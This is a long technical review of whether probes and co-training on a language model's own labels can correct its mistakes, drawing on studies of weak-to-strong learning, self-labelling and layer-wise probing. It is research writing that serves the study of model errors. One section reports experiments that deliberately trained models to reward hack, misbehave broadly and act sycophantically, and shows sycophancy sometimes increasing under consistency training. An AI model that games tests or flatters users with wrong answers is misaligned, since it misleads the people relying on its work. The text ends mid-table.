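An ordinary linear probe may not be limited enough. If the activation vectors of the 1,000 questions are linearly independent, it can fit any assignment of answers to them, including the model's 100 scattered mistakes. Possible remedies are to use more questions than weights, to reduce the number of inputs, or to penalise large weights, since giving similar vectors different answers takes large weights. Similarly, Lang and colleagues note that a student that scores their film reviews by adding up a weight for each word can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the teacher exactly, unless something such as a penalty on large weights prevents it.

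How often real mistakes are scattered like this is an empirical question. When a model's answer changes with the wording of a question, at least one of the answers is wrong, and if it is a yes/no question, at least one is right. Tan and colleagues counted errors as self-consistent if the model repeated them when resampled, so the model might still answer some of those questions correctly if they were reworded.

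### Errors in one recognisable topic

Now suppose that all 100 mistakes are on questions about drug interactions, 50 with each correct answer, and that the model gets every such question wrong. If the neighbours of drug-interaction questions are all drug-interaction questions too, no question the model gets right has a neighbour it gets wrong. So c is zero and the theory gives no guarantee. The copying probe is also perfectly robust, so by that measure it looks as good as an accurate one.

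In this case, what a probe learns depends on which distinctions it can draw. In a simple example, the activations contain just two numbers. The first, t, is 1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The second, s, is 1 for questions about drug interactions and 0 for all others. We train three kinds of probe to agree with the model as often as possible.

| What the probe can use | Lowest disagreement with the model | True error of that probe |
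|---|---|---|
| Only t | 10% | 0% |
| A weighted sum of t and s | 5% | 5% |
| Any function of t and s | 0% | 10% |

The probe given only t can't treat drug interactions differently from other questions, so it follows the pattern of the other 900 and corrects all 100 mistakes. A weighted sum such as t − 2s gives the correct answer outside the topic and always answers no within it, so it matches the model on the 50 drug-interaction questions whose correct answer is yes and corrects the other 50. No weighted sum can match the model more closely, because it can't reverse its answers within one topic only. An unrestricted probe can, so it becomes a copy of the model.

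So the least capable probe does best here, but only because its limitation stops it from reading the topic but not the correct answer. A general limit on size or weights won't reliably do this. A question's topic is probably among the easiest things to read from activations, so a probe forced to be simple may keep the topic and lose the subtler information about the answer. Near the output, even a linear probe can copy the model and end up in the bottom row.

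The example also assumes that t exists. If the model never learned the correct answers, no limit on capacity will help on this topic.

If t does exist, a few well-chosen labels would help more than restricting the probe. With only these two numbers, an expert could settle how to label all the drug-interaction questions by checking two of them, one for each possible correct answer. An expert who picks 12 of the 1,000 questions at random has only about a 20% chance of including at least one of each.

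## Does a probe trained on a model's own outputs ever correct them?

Classifiers have often become more accurate than the pseudo-labels they learned from. In the clearest cases, the labels came from one model and the classifier used the representations of another, so the views weren't strictly nested. Models have also improved by learning from their own labels, but in those experiments researchers fine-tuned or prompted the whole model instead of training a probe on its activations. Some of that training left the model's mistakes in place or made them more common.

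### Corrections and new mistakes

A probe can correct many of its teacher's mistakes without becoming more accurate than the teacher, because it may make just as many new ones. Lang and colleagues' test of their correction bound on film reviews is an example. They trained a linear classifier on SentenceBERT vectors, using labels from a rule that looks for "incredible" and "horrible". Whenever the classifier disagrees with the rule, it either corrects a mistake or makes a new one, so the drop in errors equals corrections minus new mistakes.

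The table uses this to calculate both numbers for 1,000 reviews with each true label. The counts are approximate because each published rate is the worst from five training runs, and the rates may come from different runs.

| True label | Rule's mistakes | Corrected by student | New mistakes | Student's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 110 | 95 | 25 | 40 |
| Positive | 330 | 135 | 155 | 350 |

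On positive reviews, the student corrected about two fifths of the rule's mistakes, but it mislabelled even more reviews that the rule had got right. One reason may be that the rule mislabels 33% of positive reviews but only 11% of negative ones. If these mistakes were random, a student that follows the majority of the pseudo-labels would answer "positive" only when the true probability that a review was positive was above about 70%, instead of 50%. It would then label doubtful reviews negative, which would raise its accuracy on negative reviews and lower it on positive ones.

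The teacher and student here were different systems. SentenceBERT computes its vectors without using the rule's output, whereas a language model computes its answer directly from its activations. A student that weighs individual words could have copied the rule, but this one didn't.

### Co-training GPT-3 with a smaller model

Lang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models*, used GPT-3's outputs as one view and the internal representations of DeBERTa-large, a much smaller language model, as the other. They put each question to GPT-3 in four prompts, each with one solved example, and recorded the probabilities of the answer words and some related words. A small trainable "label model" rescaled these probabilities and combined them into a prediction. The representations came from DeBERTa's second-to-last layer. The classifier on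 them consisted of DeBERTa's last layer and a linear output, so it was more flexible than an ordinary linear probe.

The two classifiers trained each other for five rounds. In the first round, each passed on the half of its labels that seemed most reliable, and this share grew by ten percentage points per round. To choose DeBERTa's most reliable labels, the researchers looked for examples whose nearest neighbours among the DeBERTa vectors had the same label. Blum and Mitchell's algorithm keeps its pseudo-labels, but this one replaced them every round, so a wrong label could be corrected later.

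The table shows accuracy in percent on three tasks: deciding whether one text implies another (RTE), making a similar decision with three possible answers (CB), and sorting questions into six types (TREC).

| Classifier | RTE | CB | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label model before co-training | 62.8 | 76.8 | 77.2 |
| Label model after co-training | 64.9 | 83.5 | 78.3 |
| DeBERTa after co-training | 67.4 | 86.2 | 80.6 |
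| DeBERTa trained on all correct labels | 93.3 | 95.2 | 96.7 |

DeBERTa became more accurate than the label model on every task, and the label model improved too. Some of these gains didn't require a loop. In a comparison run, DeBERTa trained once, on labels that the program Snorkel had derived from the same GPT-3 outputs. It reached 67.2% accuracy on RTE, compared with 59.6% for Snorkel's labels, and 81.6% on CB, compared with 70.2%. On TREC it was slightly less accurate than the labels, at 63.3% compared with 65.2%.

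Another experiment replaced GPT-3 with T0, a 3-billion-parameter model. The first view was now the word vectors at T0's input, and the trainable part was a "soft prompt" of 20 vectors placed in front of them. In a single run, co-training with DeBERTa raised T0's accuracy on RTE from 68.9% to 87.0%, close to the 90.6% it reached with correct labels.

Lang, Agrawal and colleagues call their views "highly dependent", but cite later theory under which co-training can still work if the two classifiers are different enough. On CB, T0 and DeBERTa didn't stay different. At first, DeBERTa learned from T0 labels that were 89% accurate and returned labels that were 98% accurate. But CB is so small that only 112 examples were available to train T0's soft prompt, which has 40,960 adjustable numbers. The soft prompt overfitted, its confident labels got worse, and eventually the two classifiers gave almost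 identical answers. T0's accuracy still rose from 58.9% to 67.9%, but GPT-3 and DeBERTa had done much better on the same task.

Co-training lowered T0's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, from 56.4% to 49.1%. The researchers blame the quality of the labels. Labels carry no information when their two error rates, α and β, add up to 1. After the first training step, the sum was 0.93 for DeBERTa's confident labels and 0.98 for T0's next batch. The sum for the model in the running example is only 0.2, so its labels wouldn't fail for this reason.

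### Students stronger than their teachers

GPT-3 is much larger than the DeBERTa model that learned from it. Burns and colleagues' *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) did the reverse, training strong language models on the outputs of weaker ones. Lang and colleagues describe it as a large study that found widespread improvement over the teachers, and they developed their theory partly to explain this result. They trace the observation that a student can outperform its teacher to Buciluă and colleagues (2006).

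These results make a perfect copy look less inevitable. Lang and colleagues cite experiments by Stanton and colleagues, who found that students don't match their teachers exactly even when they have the capacity to. Stanton and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of optimising large networks. A linear probe is more likely to copy its teacher closely, because its best weights are much easier to find. If a weighted sum of the activations reproduces the model's outputs, ordinary training will usually come close to it.

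A strong student also has knowledge that its weak teacher lacks, while a probe on the teacher's own activations can only use what the teacher has already computed. Those activations could contain more information than the teacher's answer does, but we can't infer how often they do from the gains of strong students over weak teachers.

### A model that learns from its own labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained model on its own labels, without a separate teacher. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others, rather than simply accepting the model's answer to each question.

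The search usually starts with eight randomly labelled examples. At each step it picks an example and gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, given the rest. It keeps the new label if this improves the set as a whole, and sometimes if it doesn't. Simple rules exclude contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same maths problem as correct.

The researchers tested ICM on judging solutions to maths problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca). The table gives accuracy in percent. For Alpaca, each dataset label is one person's judgement, while each test label is the majority vote of four people.

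| Task | Unsupervised probe | Fine-tuned on ICM labels | Fine-tuned on dataset labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The pretrained models often did no better than guessing when asked directly, so fine-tuning on their own labels improved them a great deal. But the search had revised those labels before fine-tuning began. A probe trained on a model's separate answers to 1,000 questions wouldn't have the advantage of revised labels.

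The probe in the table comes from contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that uses neither correct labels nor the model's answers. CCS records the activations for each question twice, once with "yes" appended and once with "no", and looks for a direction along which the two versions get confident, opposite scores. The results for GSM8K and TruthfulQA suggest that activations can be a better guide to the truth than direct answers. However, they somewhat overstate how well CCS works without labels, because the researchers used correct labels to pick the best layer and to decide which end of the direction means true.

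*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains gains like ICM's as a form of regularisation. A set of labels is coherent if the pretrained model assigns the whole set a high probability, or equivalently, if the set has a short description in terms of what the model has learned. Preferring coherent labels can rule out many accidental patterns, but the most coherent pattern isn't necessarily the one we want.

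To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues built a task that defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but they told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. When they removed the rule against contradictions on Alpaca, the search almost always gave every example the same label. Identical labels are easy to predict from one another, but they are useless, and they contradict each other by rating each of two replies above the other.

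The method nevertheless worked on a commercial scale. Wen and colleagues had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that model to train an assistant. The assistant had the same average score as one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

### When another pattern is easier to find

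Benchmarks such as GSM8K may make these methods look too reliable, because no feature of their examples is more noticeable to the model than correctness. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) adds distractions. It compares prompting methods and linear probes on the same Llama 3.1 models, but doesn't test fine-tuning. One prompting method resembles self-training, because the model labels examples that then become the worked examples in its next prompt. The probes learned from the structure of the model's activations or from an easier task with trusted labels, not from the model's answers.

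In one test, each method had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. The researchers then added a sentence in which a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered it by less than 5 points for most of them, and a change of tense by less than 2.

In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were true. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. The exception was a group of probes that combined many directions in the activations. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) also reports that, on a mixture of maths problems and political opinions, the self-labelling prompts ended up marking all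 politically liberal answers as correct.

Labels from an easier task sometimes helped. A probe trained to recognise true statements about which of two numbers is larger also had to rank malicious computer commands above safe ones. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it reached an AUROC of 0.87. When at least 99% of the unlabelled training examples were safe, no other method without correct labels for the task got above 0.75. But in the 8-billion-parameter model, the same kind of probe reached only 0.67. A small number of trusted labels can thus help a probe find the right pattern, provided the model represents both tasks similarly.

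### Mistakes that became more common

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute studied what happens when a model's unwanted behaviour is itself consistent. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, producing 108 test models. They then trained these models further with seven methods that reward consistency, in 602 runs, and measured the behaviour again. Five of the methods fine-tune a model on labels it produced itself. The other two train it so that its responses or activations on a biased prompt match those on a neutral one.

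The table covers three of the behaviours. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task. Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training data, such as risky financial advice, to other subjects. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. In plain self-training, the control, the model trains on one greedy answer per prompt. The table gives changes in the misbehaviour rate in percentage points.

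| Behaviour | Share of runs that reduced it | Change after plain self-training | Change after matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −7.1 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −0.8 | −17.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | −0.7 | +18.8 |

For the fourth behaviour, relying on misleading clues in restaurant reviews, half of the runs reduced it and half didn't.

Plain self-training left sycophancy almost unchanged, as one would expect if the model mostly learned to repeat itself. Choosing the most confident of three answers raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and having the model rewrite its own draft raised it by 7.8. Co-training also selects confident labels, so it could make the model's confident mistakes more common.

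Matching activations had the largest effects in both directions. For sycophancy, the method pushes the model's activations on a prompt containing the user's wrong answer towards its activations on the same problem without that answer. Earlier work reported that this reduces sycophancy, but Africa and Mani point out that the models in that work usually gave sound responses to neutral prompts. Their own models were already sycophantic, so even the responses to neutral prompts often contained the flaw.

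Sycophancy also increased mainly in models without instruction tuning. Africa and Mani compared two of these Llama models with their instruction-tuned versions, and found an average increase of 19.8 points in the models without instruction tuning and an average change of −0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions. They created all of these behaviours through fine-tuning, so naturally occurring mistakes may respond differently.

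### Random and systematic mistakes

In theory, a student can average out a teacher's random mistakes but tends to copy systematic ones. The result for sycophancy after plain self-training is consistent with such copying. Sycophantic answers follow a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, so every sycophantic pseudo-label trains the student toward the same mistake.

The decline in reward hacking is weaker evidence for the first part. The responses were more varied. Africa and Mani found that the labels a small and a large model produced for the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But plain self-training takes no vote and uses greedy answers, which contain no sampling noise, so averaging could only happen across similar prompts on which the model behaved differently.

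Africa and Mani favour another explanation, that the pseudo-labels differ in content and style from what the model would otherwise produce, and that training on them shifts its behaviour. Reward hacking fell further when they replaced some of the labels with ones from the version of the model that had not yet been taught to misbehave. Labels from a stronger model made the improvement smaller, although they should have helped too if label quality were all that mattered.

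One experiment by Wen and colleagues seems to contradict the theory. They added random errors to correct labels until the labels were only as accurate as ICM's, then gave each set to the model as examples in a prompt. The model did substantially better with the ICM labels, although ICM's errors are presumably systematic. Wen and colleagues suspect that the ICM labels fit the model's own understanding of the task.

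The number of examples may also matter. Suppose all questions on some topic have the same answer, and each label is wrong with probability 0.1. With three labelled questions, the majority label is wrong 2.8% of the time. Random mistakes disappear only when the student has enough similar examples and combines them properly, and a prompt holds a limited number (160 for Alpaca). Copying systematic mistakes, by contrast, at least preserves the accuracy of the labels.

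The DeBERTa results show that students can correct some mistakes of a real language model, but overall accuracy doesn't show which ones. A vote over repeated samples can already correct mistakes that a model makes only occasionally, so a probe would add something only if it also corrected mistakes that the model repeats, such as the answer about simvastatin.

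## Do probes at different layers count as different views?

Treating each of a transformer's dozens of layers as a separate view gains nothing under the strict definition, because the layers are nested too. But a simple probe can read different things from different layers, and in some tasks the correct answer becomes readable before the answer the model is about to give. A probe could correct a mistake that the model always repeats by reading a layer where the mistake hasn't yet appeared.

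### A chain of nested views

Write H₁, H₂, …, H_L for the full states of the layers, meaning the vectors at all positions. Each layer computes its state from the previous one, and under greedy decoding the last state fixes the answer B:

question → H₁ → H₂ → … → H_L → B.

By the data processing inequality, information about the label Y can shrink along this chain but can't grow:

I(Y; H₁) ≥ I(Y; H₂) ≥ … ≥ I(Y; H_L) ≥ I(Y; B).

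Nearly all of the information loss happens at the last step, when the model turns its state into an answer. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that the full state at every layer identifies the question, up to rounding. The state therefore carries the full bit of information about the correct answer, while the model's answer carries only 0.53 bits.

The proof that activations and answers are dependent also applies to two layers. If two layers were independent given the label, the label would determine the later layer's state, so all 500 questions whose correct answer is yes would produce the same vectors there. That could happen only if the network had discarded everything except the label. In a real network, knowing the label but not the question leaves log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, of uncertainty about a layer's state, and knowing any other layer's state removes all of it. The dependence between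 two layers is therefore about 9 bits, compared with 0.469 bits between a layer and the model's answer.

These numbers apply to readers with unlimited computation. As Xu and colleagues showed, computation can create usable information, so a linear probe may find the label in layer 16 even if it couldn't in layer 8. If the label becomes readable at an earlier layer than the model's upcoming answer does, a probe placed between those layers could express the correct classifier but not one that copies the model's answer. The weaker co-training conditions require this kind of limit.

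### Models that err on cue

Mallen and colleagues looked for such layers in the 96 models they had fine-tuned to answer correctly for "Alice" and wrongly for "Bob". They had fine-tuned each of 8 pretrained models (410 million to 12 billion parameters) separately on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions.

Probes trained on Alice's prompts still gave the correct answer on Bob's prompts mainly in the middle layers. Early layers gave little signal of any kind. In later layers the results were less predictable, and some probes switched to Bob's answers.

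To avoid this, Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer that was nearly as informative as the best one. They subtracted 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing, from each layer's AUROC on Alice's prompts, and picked the first layer to reach 95% of the highest result. If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, for example, they would pick the first layer with at least 0.88.

The 89% recovery reported earlier comes from layers chosen in this way. Zero recovery is an AUROC of 0.53, the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and full recovery is 0.89, the score of a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts, so 89% corresponds to about 0.85. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones. The best method recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79.

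A final-layer probe trained on Bob's prompts with correct labels reached 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 on Alice's prompts, so the late layers still held the correct answer. They also held the answer the model was about to give. The two answers coincide on Alice's prompts, so training on those prompts didn't determine which one a probe would follow.

It is unclear how far this carries over to natural mistakes. Mallen and colleagues mostly fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and may have left the computation of the correct answer intact. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the best method's recovery in the harder test fell from 76% to 69%, averaged over all models except the largest.

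### Mistakes that nobody trained in

Newer experiments look at ordinary mistakes. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes at every layer, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. On TruthfulQA, in Llama-3.1-8B, the first probe's accuracy rose steadily with depth, while the second's lagged behind in the earlier layers and then rose sharply. The first probe became more accurate than the model only after the middle layers, so there may be few layers where a probe can predict the correct option well but can't yet predict the model's choice.

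The table compares this model with its probe for the correct option, at the layer the researchers selected. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy | Same option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7 | 76.3 | 62.1 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 59.9 | 89.1 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 32.6 | 36.6 | 53.7 |
| MMLU STEM (science knowledge) | 54.7 | 54.9 | 91.1 |

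The three TruthfulQA figures limit how much the probe's errors can overlap with the model's. Out of 1,000 questions, the model gets 433 wrong. The figures imply that the probe corrects between 196 and about 288 of these and makes at most about 92 new mistakes. On GSM8K the probe and the model disagree even more often, but the probe is barely more accurate, so many of its errors just differ from the model's.

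Part of the large gain on BBQ-Age may come from the probe learning the benchmark rather than reading the model's knowledge. The correct answer to about half of the BBQ questions is "undetermined", which the model rarely picks, and a probe trained on correct labels can learn to pick it more often. The science knowledge result is more relevant to a question like the one about simvastatin. On science questions, the probe almost always chose the same option as the model, even though it was trained on correct labels.

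Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, followed factual questions through four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each possible answer, such as "Argentina", he averaged the last-position vectors of all the questions to which the model gave that answer. He then checked whether the vector for a new question lay closest to the average for the answer the model gave. In Llama-3.1-8B, it did for 32% of questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15. The other models showed similar jumps, between 62% and 71% of the way through the network.

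When the model answered a question wrongly, moving the question's vector towards the average vector for the right answer corrected at most 1% of the mistakes if done before the jump, and 83% to 97% if done late in the network. This may be because the answer reaches the last position only at the jump and overwrites whatever was there, though Rana didn't test this. If so, a probe that reads an earlier layer at that position wouldn't pick up the wrong answer, but it probably wouldn't pick up much of the right one either.

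After the jump, the vectors reflect the given answer more than the true one. At 90% of the depth, the averages identified the given answer for 86% to 94% of questions, while averages built from true answers identified the true one for 61% to 75%. For some mistakes, though, the vectors still carry information about the right answer. Rana calls a wrong answer a near miss if the model picks the right option when the question is multiple choice. For near misses, the right answer's average was typically the closest or second closest to the vector already at the jump. For other mistakes, its median rank was between 4 and 8. The model's final output probabilities separated near misses from other mistakes about as well, so the intermediate layer added little beyond the outputs here.

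In arithmetic, the correct answer and the answer a model is about to give can become readable at similar layers. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B sums of three-digit numbers, chosen so that the model got half of them wrong. They trained some probes to read the first digit of the true sum and others to read the first digit of the model's answer. Both sets improved at similar depths, so on this task no layer made the correct answer readable well before the model's answer. The better types of probe reached about 90% accuracy only in the last few layers. The numbers to be added were readable at layer 5, which suggests that the probes weren't simply doing the addition themselves.

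### A hidden output can still be predictable

A probe may find something that predicts the output even at layers where the output isn't readable yet. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a user's wrong opinion to multiple-choice questions. Seven models then gave the user's answer on 63.7% of questions on average. They traced the shift with the logit lens, which uses the model's final conversion step to turn the vectors of earlier layers into token scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's option became dominant around layer 19.

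When the prompt contained an opinion, the layers before that didn't clearly favour either option, so the model had no strong preference for the correct answer to abandon. The logit lens detects only what already resembles an output, and a trained probe might find more. But a probe trained on the model's answers could just as well detect the user's opinion, which is in the prompt from the start, and predict the mistake from that.

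*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found a similar order of events within sycophantic answers when it compared three kinds of sycophancy in one model. Linear probes told the three kinds apart perfectly at layer 18, but the logit lens gave almost the same token probabilities for all three until about layer 23, and the output settled only around layers 32 and 33. Removing the relevant part of the activations had little effect at layer 18 and about 80 times as much several layers later. So a probe can detect a cue well before the layers where the model uses it.

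The model's choice may also be present in another form. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) again uses multiple-choice questions with a letter for each option. Middle-layer probes at the line break after the last option could identify the winning option. The letter became readable only in later layers, near the point where the model had to produce it. When the researchers shuffled the letters but kept the options in order, the early signal followed the option's position and the late signal followed the letter. Wong and colleagues treat the winning option and the correct one as the same, so their probes don't show which of the two the middle layers hold when the model is wrong. But a probe that can't read the upcoming "B" may still copy the model's choice of the second option.

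The token position matters as well as the layer. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) probed seven models for signs that an answer to a trivia question would be wrong. In two of the models, the signal was significantly stronger before the first answer token than four tokens later. But in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its finished answer predicted errors better than the best probe did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.752 for confidence and 0.671 for the probe.

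### Combining several layers

If no single layer is reliable, one could combine several. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this for a model that passes its state through the same stack of layers four times. The paper takes vectors from three layers on each pass and joins them all into a list of 24,576 numbers, from which one linear probe predicts whether an answer is correct. With full states, joining a later layer to an earlier one adds no information, though it can make the existing information easier to use. The joined list is also a single, larger view, and it includes whatever the latest layer shows about the coming answer.

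Another approach keeps the probes separate. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses an ensemble of six probes to look for falsehoods, each fitted on its own layer, at depths from 30% to 90% of the network. Averaging such probes cancels errors only if they make different ones. All six learn from the same labels, so if the labels came from the model's answers, the probes could all learn the same 100 mistakes, and their average would repeat them.

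Probes at neighbouring layers are the least likely to differ. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares the weights of correctness probes across layers and finds blocks of layers with similar probe weights, with an average similarity of 0.81. Probes at six layers may therefore amount to only two or three distinct ones. Similar weights don't prove that the probes make the same errors, though, since the activations also change from layer to layer. Few studies seem to have directly counted the mistakes that probes at different layers share.

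Mallen and colleagues provide indirect evidence that probe scores at different layers don't always vary together. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the scores from all layers on Alice's easy questions, to describe how the scores usually vary together, and flagged questions whose scores were far from this pattern. With supervised probes, the method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of about 0.94. It needed no examples of Bob's errors, but it detected a change in how the model was working, which doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer. It also needs plenty of trusted examples, and the expert's 12 questions are too few to determine how scores from 32 layers vary together.

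### Choosing a layer

Using an earlier layer makes it harder for a probe to copy the output, but the layer's signal about the label may be weaker. In *The Confidence Manifold*, correctness was easiest to read between 46% and 75% of the way through the larger models, and at the final layer of the GPT-2 models. A middle layer is a reasonable starting point, but finding the best one requires testing on the task at hand.

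The rule of Mallen and colleagues can't replace this test if the only labels are the model's answers, because it would then pick the first layer whose probe predicts those answers well.

A better test is to train a probe at each layer on the model's answers to one set of questions, then use a separate set with known correct answers to measure the probe's accuracy and the share of the model's wrong answers that it repeats. The second set must be separate because the probe may have memorised its training labels. Both quantities are then plotted against depth. A third line, for the share of the model's right answers that the probe gets wrong, helps to explain the other two.

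With invented numbers, the result for 1,000 test questions might look like this:

| Layer | Model's 100 wrong answers repeated | Model's 900 right answers missed | Accuracy on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 45 | 360 | 59.5% |
| 16 | 40 | 36 | 92.4% |
| 24 | 80 | 18 | 90.2% |
| 32 | 100 | 0 | 90.0% |

The probe at layer 8 repeats fewer than half of the model's mistakes, but only because it is close to guessing. Its error rate is about the same whether the model is right or wrong, so its errors are the closest to being independent of the model's, but it is also the least useful probe. The probe at layer 16 is wrong on 40% of the model's mistakes and 4% of the other questions, so its errors are far from independent. But it is more accurate than the model, because it corrects 60 mistakes and makes only 36 new ones. The layer to look for is one where the probe is already accurate and the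 share of the model's mistakes it repeats hasn't yet risen towards 100%.

A second probe, trained on correct labels, is worth plotting in the same way. If it is accurate at layer 16 and the probe trained on the model's answers isn't, the layer contains the correct label and the pseudo-labels are causing the other probe's errors. If neither probe corrects any mistakes, changing the training labels won't help, but another layer, position or type of probe might.

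The 12 questions that the expert checked would contain only about one of the model's mistakes, far too few for such a plot. Estimating the share of repeated mistakes to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 mistakes, which requires about 1,000 questions with known answers. One could run the test on an older subject that has an answer key and use the chosen layer on the new subject, provided the model's mistakes arise at a similar depth in both.

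## Do different kinds of probe and text readers make different errors?

Two classifiers that read the same layer can make different errors because they use its activations differently. A text reader (a classifier or language model that sees only the text) can differ even more because it also draws on its own training. Several studies found that combining such classifiers improves accuracy, while others found no gain. Nearly all relied on correct labels, so they don't show whether the classifiers could train each other on a new task.

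### Two learners, one view

In 2000, Goldman and Zhou proposed a form of co-training without two views. They trained two different learning algorithms on the same data and let each label examples for the other, as Wang and Zhou explain in *Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms* (2007). Wang and Zhou worked out when this can succeed, and their argument is based on counting conflicts with the training labels.

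Suppose a student trains on l trusted labels and u pseudo-labels from a teacher that is wrong on a share a of the examples. A perfect classifier conflicts with about u·a of these labels, namely the teacher's mistakes. A classifier with error rate b that disagrees with the teacher on a share d of the examples conflicts with about l·b + u·d of them. Training picks the classifier with the fewest conflicts, so the perfect one beats the other if

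l·b + u·d > u·a.

If d is greater than a, this holds for any number of pseudo-labels. If d is smaller, it holds only while u is below l·b/(a − d).

In the running example, the model is the teacher and a is 0.1. A copying probe has d = 0 and b = 0.1, so with the expert's 12 labels, the perfect probe fits the training labels better only if the model supplies fewer than 12 pseudo-labels. With all 988 pseudo-labels, the copying probe conflicts with about one training label and the perfect probe with about 99. A learner whose errors are independent of the model's doesn't have this problem, because its disagreement with the model is lowest when it makes no errors. As calculated earlier, that disagreement is 0.1 + 0.8e, where e is the learner's error rate.

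Disagreement between the trained student and its teacher helps when it makes the inaccurate candidates fit the training labels badly, but more disagreement is not always better. A probe that disagrees with the model on 18% of the questions must be wrong on at least 8%, because the model is wrong on only 10%.

The theorem bounds the student's new error by b₀ + (u/l)(a − d), where b₀ bounds its error before the round and d is its disagreement with the teacher afterwards. This bound is lower than b₀ if d exceeds a. But at 95% confidence and with only 1,000 classifiers to choose from, the theorem's other conditions can all hold only if the teacher supplies more than 60 million wrong labels.

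In their 2017 paper, Wang and Zhou prove a version that needs far less data, about 530 trusted labels for the same 1,000 classifiers and an initial error of 20%. This version guarantees an improvement after one round if the student's disagreement with the teacher exceeds the teacher's error by more than half of the student's initial error. A probe that starts at 20% would have to end up disagreeing with the model on more than 20% of the questions, so it would still be wrong on more than 10%, which is the model's own error rate. The theorem can therefore show that such a probe improves, but not that it becomes more accurate than the model.

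Gains stop as the number of pseudo-labels grows. When u is much larger than l, the student is in effect learning to reproduce the teacher's labels. If the student can express the teacher's classifier, its disagreement with the teacher shrinks towards zero and its error rate approaches the teacher's, so neither can improve the other any further.

Wang and Zhou tested the method with a support vector machine and naive Bayes, which used the same features. The table shows percentages before and after 50 rounds, averaged over 20 runs.

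| Data set | Trusted labels | Support vector machine's error | Naive Bayes's error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess endgames | 70 | 13.7 → 13.4 | 22.0 → 16.4 | 17.5 → 9.6 |
| Mushrooms | 6 | 17.3 → 13.0 | 16.8 → 13.4 | 6.0 → 2.7 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 40 | 35.5 → 35.9 | 39.2 → 39.6 | 18.1 → 9.3 |

Two of the three results fit the theory. On chess endgames, the initial disagreement was larger than the support vector machine's error but smaller than that of naive Bayes, and co-training improved naive Bayes a lot but the support vector machine hardly at all. On tic-tac-toe, disagreement was well below both error rates, and neither classifier improved. But on mushrooms, both improved even though they disagreed on only 6% of the examples, so large disagreement can't be necessary for improvement.

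In the chess result, the weaker classifier gained the most but never caught up with the stronger one. A probe that learns from a language model might likewise improve without matching the model.

### Different probes on the same activations

Which tokens a probe reads can matter more than how flexible the probe is. In the typing-error experiment of David and colleagues, a linear probe and a more flexible one lost about the same amount of accuracy when they read the same token, while probes that combined all tokens lost almost none.

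*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a larger comparison of probes trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. It covers many types of probe, all of which read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and, with one exception, were trained only on short prompts. They differed mainly in how they combined information across tokens. A mean probe averages its scores over all tokens. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others. A rolling attention probe applies such weights within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. A MultiMax probe adds up the highest single-token score from each of several learned scoring rules.

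The table gives error rates in percent for these probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when it judges the prompt by reading it as text. The long prompts were mostly code and could be up to about a million tokens long.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
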